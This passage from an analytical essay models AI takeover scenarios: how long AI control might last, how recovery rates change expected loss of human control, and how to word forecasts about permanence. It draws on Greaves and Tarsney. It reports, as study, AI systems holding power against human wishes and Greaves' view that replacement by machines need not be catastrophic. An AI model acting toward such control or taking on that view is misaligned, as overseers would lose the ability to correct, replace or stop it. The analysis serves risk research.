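In a billion-year future, raising r from 0 to 0.000001 cuts the expected loss of human control by a factor of 1,000, from a billion years to about a million. That leaves about 999 million years under human control.

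Greaves suggests that "a large fraction" could mean 90% of the expected value, though 50% would also be reasonable. With the 50% threshold, a takeover by the million-year regime is an existential catastrophe only if the future lasts less than about 1.6 million years. With the 90% threshold, the limit is about 215,000 years. A takeover by the hardening regime is an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold but not the 90% threshold, however long the future is.

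If the length of the future is uncertain, the result also depends on how the modeller averages. Suppose the future has a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 10% chance of lasting a billion. The million-year regime then takes up about 90% of the future on average, because humans almost never escape within 10,000 years. But it destroys only about 0.1% of the expected value, because nearly all of that value lies in the billion-year future. This takeover would not be an existential catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, even though humanity would probably lose almost its entire future.

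Greaves also considers a definition based on the value an event actually destroys. By that standard, nobody can be sure at the time whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe, because the regime might be short-lived. If the future is a million years long, the regime with an average lifetime of a million years has a 41% chance of lasting for more than 90% of it. This definition suits a simulation, where a modeller can follow each run to its end and count the runs that lose most of their value.

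The 0.1% figure depends heavily on the three assumptions. If the extinction rate under AI control is also one in a million per year, humans have an even chance of recovering before they die out, and the expected loss in a billion-year future rises to about 50%. If humans recover but then face a takeover rate of 0.01 per year, they get about a century of control for every million years of AI rule, and the loss is about 99.99%.

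Changing the value of each year has a smaller effect. Suppose value grew with the cube of time, as it might if humans were spreading through space, and this growth could begin only after recovery. The loss would then be about 0.4%.

Adding up existential risks can also mislead when some takeovers are recoverable. *Total existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, explains that such totals usually assume existential catastrophes differ in probability but hardly in severity. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction and a separate 10% chance of a takeover by the million-year regime. Over a billion years, the extinction risk reduces the future's expected value by 1%, and the takeover risk reduces it by only 0.01%. Adding the two probabilities to get "11% existential risk" would make the takeover look like the bigger problem.

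### Objections to counting only the share

The end of AI control does not help the people who have already lived and died under it. With 8 billion people living 80 years each, about 100 trillion people would live and die during a million years of AI rule. The calculation treats this as a 0.1% loss because so many others would live later. That follows naturally if the value of a future is the total of everyone's welfare, but Greaves notes that this view is controversial. Someone who thinks later lives can't make up for earlier ones would consider the million years themselves rather than their share of a billion years.

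Years under AI control might also have negative value. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them, and then life returns to normal. With enough victims, this would destroy as much expected value as extinction, even though it would end by 2200. Greaves suggests that people who want to exclude such cases could add permanence as a separate condition. An AI regime that caused suffering on this scale and then fell would meet the expected-value definition without being permanent in any ordinary sense.

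Humans may also regain control too late to take some opportunities. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of independent groups setting out to colonise space in different directions, after which coordinating everyone might never again be possible. If an AI regime sent out such expeditions and then lost power on Earth, humans would regain control of their planet but not of the places the expeditions had reached. Some effects of the regime would therefore be permanent even though it had ended. The calculation omits this loss because it gives a year of human control the same value before and after the regime.

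The society that regains control may also be very different from the one that lost it. A million years is long enough for people to evolve into another species. Greaves does not think this would matter in itself, provided that the successors were intelligent and could have good lives. She applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that replacement by intelligent, sentient machines need not be a catastrophe. People who value human self-government for its own sake would disagree. "AI systems hold power against human wishes" describes who is in control. Whether that is an existential catastrophe is a separate question about value.

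### Events that cancel a lasting difference

The formula for years under AI control also appears in a debate about longtermism, the view that what people should do now depends mainly on its effects on the far future. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) examines the objection that the effects of present actions fade too quickly for the far future to matter so much.

In Tarsney's main example, a philanthropist can give $1 million to people in extreme poverty or spend it on preventing existential catastrophes. He estimates that the cash would do as much good as 3,000 additional years of healthy life. By his deliberately low estimate, the prevention work would raise the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years by only 2 in 100 trillion, but the benefit could last for a very long time.

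The effect of the philanthropist's work would last until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether the philanthropist succeeded. A negative event destroys the civilisation the philanthropist helped to save. A positive event creates a civilisation where there would otherwise have been none, for instance if another intelligent species evolved on Earth after humans died out.

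Let k be the yearly rate of these events (Tarsney calls it r). If civilisation stays on Earth and produces the same value v every year, the benefit is

```
expected benefit = q · v · (1 − e^(−kT)) / k
```

where q is the increase in the chance of survival and T is now measured from 1,000 years ahead. If k is one in a million per year, the benefit lasts about a million years on average. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion healthy years of life per year, so the prevention work is worth about 120 healthy years, or 4% of what the cash transfers achieve. It does better than the cash only if k is below about one in 25 million per year.

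Space settlement makes the case for prevention much stronger. If civilisation spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, its value grows roughly with the cube of time, and prevention is the better choice if k is below about 1 in 5,500 per year. The published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), compares prevention with a more effective health programme and puts this threshold at about 1 in 7,400.

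The published version also notes that the model applies to other lasting changes, such as better political institutions. Preventing an AI takeover fits it well. The benefit disappears if humans would have regained control anyway, or if a later takeover succeeds. In the two-state model with recovery, the difference between a world that avoided a takeover and one that did not therefore shrinks at the combined rate λ + r:

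```
difference in the chance of human control after t years = e^(−(λ + r)t)

average gain in years of human control = 1/(λ + r)
```

If the takeover rate λ is 0.01 per year and r is 0.000001 per year, preventing one takeover gains just under 100 years of human control on average, compared with exactly 100 years if AI control is absorbing. Whether AI control is permanent barely changes the value of preventing a takeover in this model, because another takeover will probably follow within a century or two. Prevention gains much more if humans use the time to lower λ or reach secured human control.

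### How uncertainty preserves the value of the far future

Tarsney replies that nobody knows k, and that even a small chance of a very low rate preserves much of the far future's expected value. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the probability of space settlement below 1 in 1,000, or to put the probability that k is at most one in a million per year, given settlement, below 1 in 1,000. Those two minimum probabilities are enough to make prevention at least 158 times as valuable as the cash transfers. The lowest rates dominate the expected value, just as they dominated the mean when escape times were uncertain.

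This reply depends heavily on space settlement. If civilisation stays on Earth for 500 million years, prevention is worth at most 20 times as much as the cash, even if k is zero. A 1-in-1,000 chance that k is zero then adds only 2% of the value of the cash, and that chance would have to be at least 5% for it alone to make prevention worth as much as the cash. This is partly because Tarsney's estimate of q is low, and a higher estimate would make prevention look much better.

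Tarsney is also uneasy about resting a decision on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. On some plausible views, prevention comes out ahead only because of assumptions whose joint probability is 1 in a billion billion or less. Someone who ignores chances that small would choose the cash.

For AI takeover, a similar effect appears at less extreme probabilities. This example uses the earlier range of escape rates, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million per year, and again assumes that every escape restores lasting human control. In a billion-year future, humans then lose control for an average of 7.2 million years after a takeover. Adding a 1% chance that ε is zero raises this average to about 17 million years. That 1% accounts for 10 million of them, so the expected loss depends more on the probability the modeller gives to true permanence than on the whole range of escape rates.

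That 1% hardly affects forecasts for the next 1,000 years, so two people could agree on those forecasts and still disagree by a factor of two or more about how bad a takeover would be.

### Wording a claim about permanence

A forecast can avoid most of these ambiguities by replacing "permanent" with a horizon, a probability and a description of what would count as recovery. With the same range of rates, and no chance that ε is zero, a modeller could write:

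If AI systems take control, there is a 79% chance that humans will not regain the power to correct, replace or stop them within 1,000 years, and a 29% chance that humans will not regain it within a million years. Recovery counts only if humans keep that power for at least a century. These figures assume that humans survive and that every escape from AI control returns power to them.

Giving survival probabilities at two horizons helps because forecasts that agree at one can differ widely at the other. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI control is equally likely to last forever or to collapse within decades, while another thinks it has a constant escape rate and a median lifetime of a million years. Both would give it a 50% chance of lasting a million years, but for 1,000 years the first would say 50% and the second 99.9%. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this distinction by saying that an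 institution might be "50% likely to be very stable", which is different from having a 50% chance of surviving.

Forecasters should define recovery by specifying who has to regain power, over what, and for how long. Without a minimum duration, a rebellion that held one city for a week might count. Forecasters should also explain how they treat extinction. Worlds where everyone has died should count toward the probability of no return, but giving their share separately lets readers see how much of the risk comes from extinction and how much from AI systems keeping power over survivors.

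The suggested wording does not mention value, so people who disagree about ethics can use the same forecast. Greaves sees a general trade-off in which a more descriptive definition is more informative but covers fewer cases. A modeller who also wants to call the outcome an existential catastrophe can add the assumed length of the future, the value of a year under AI control and the fraction of expected value that has to be lost.
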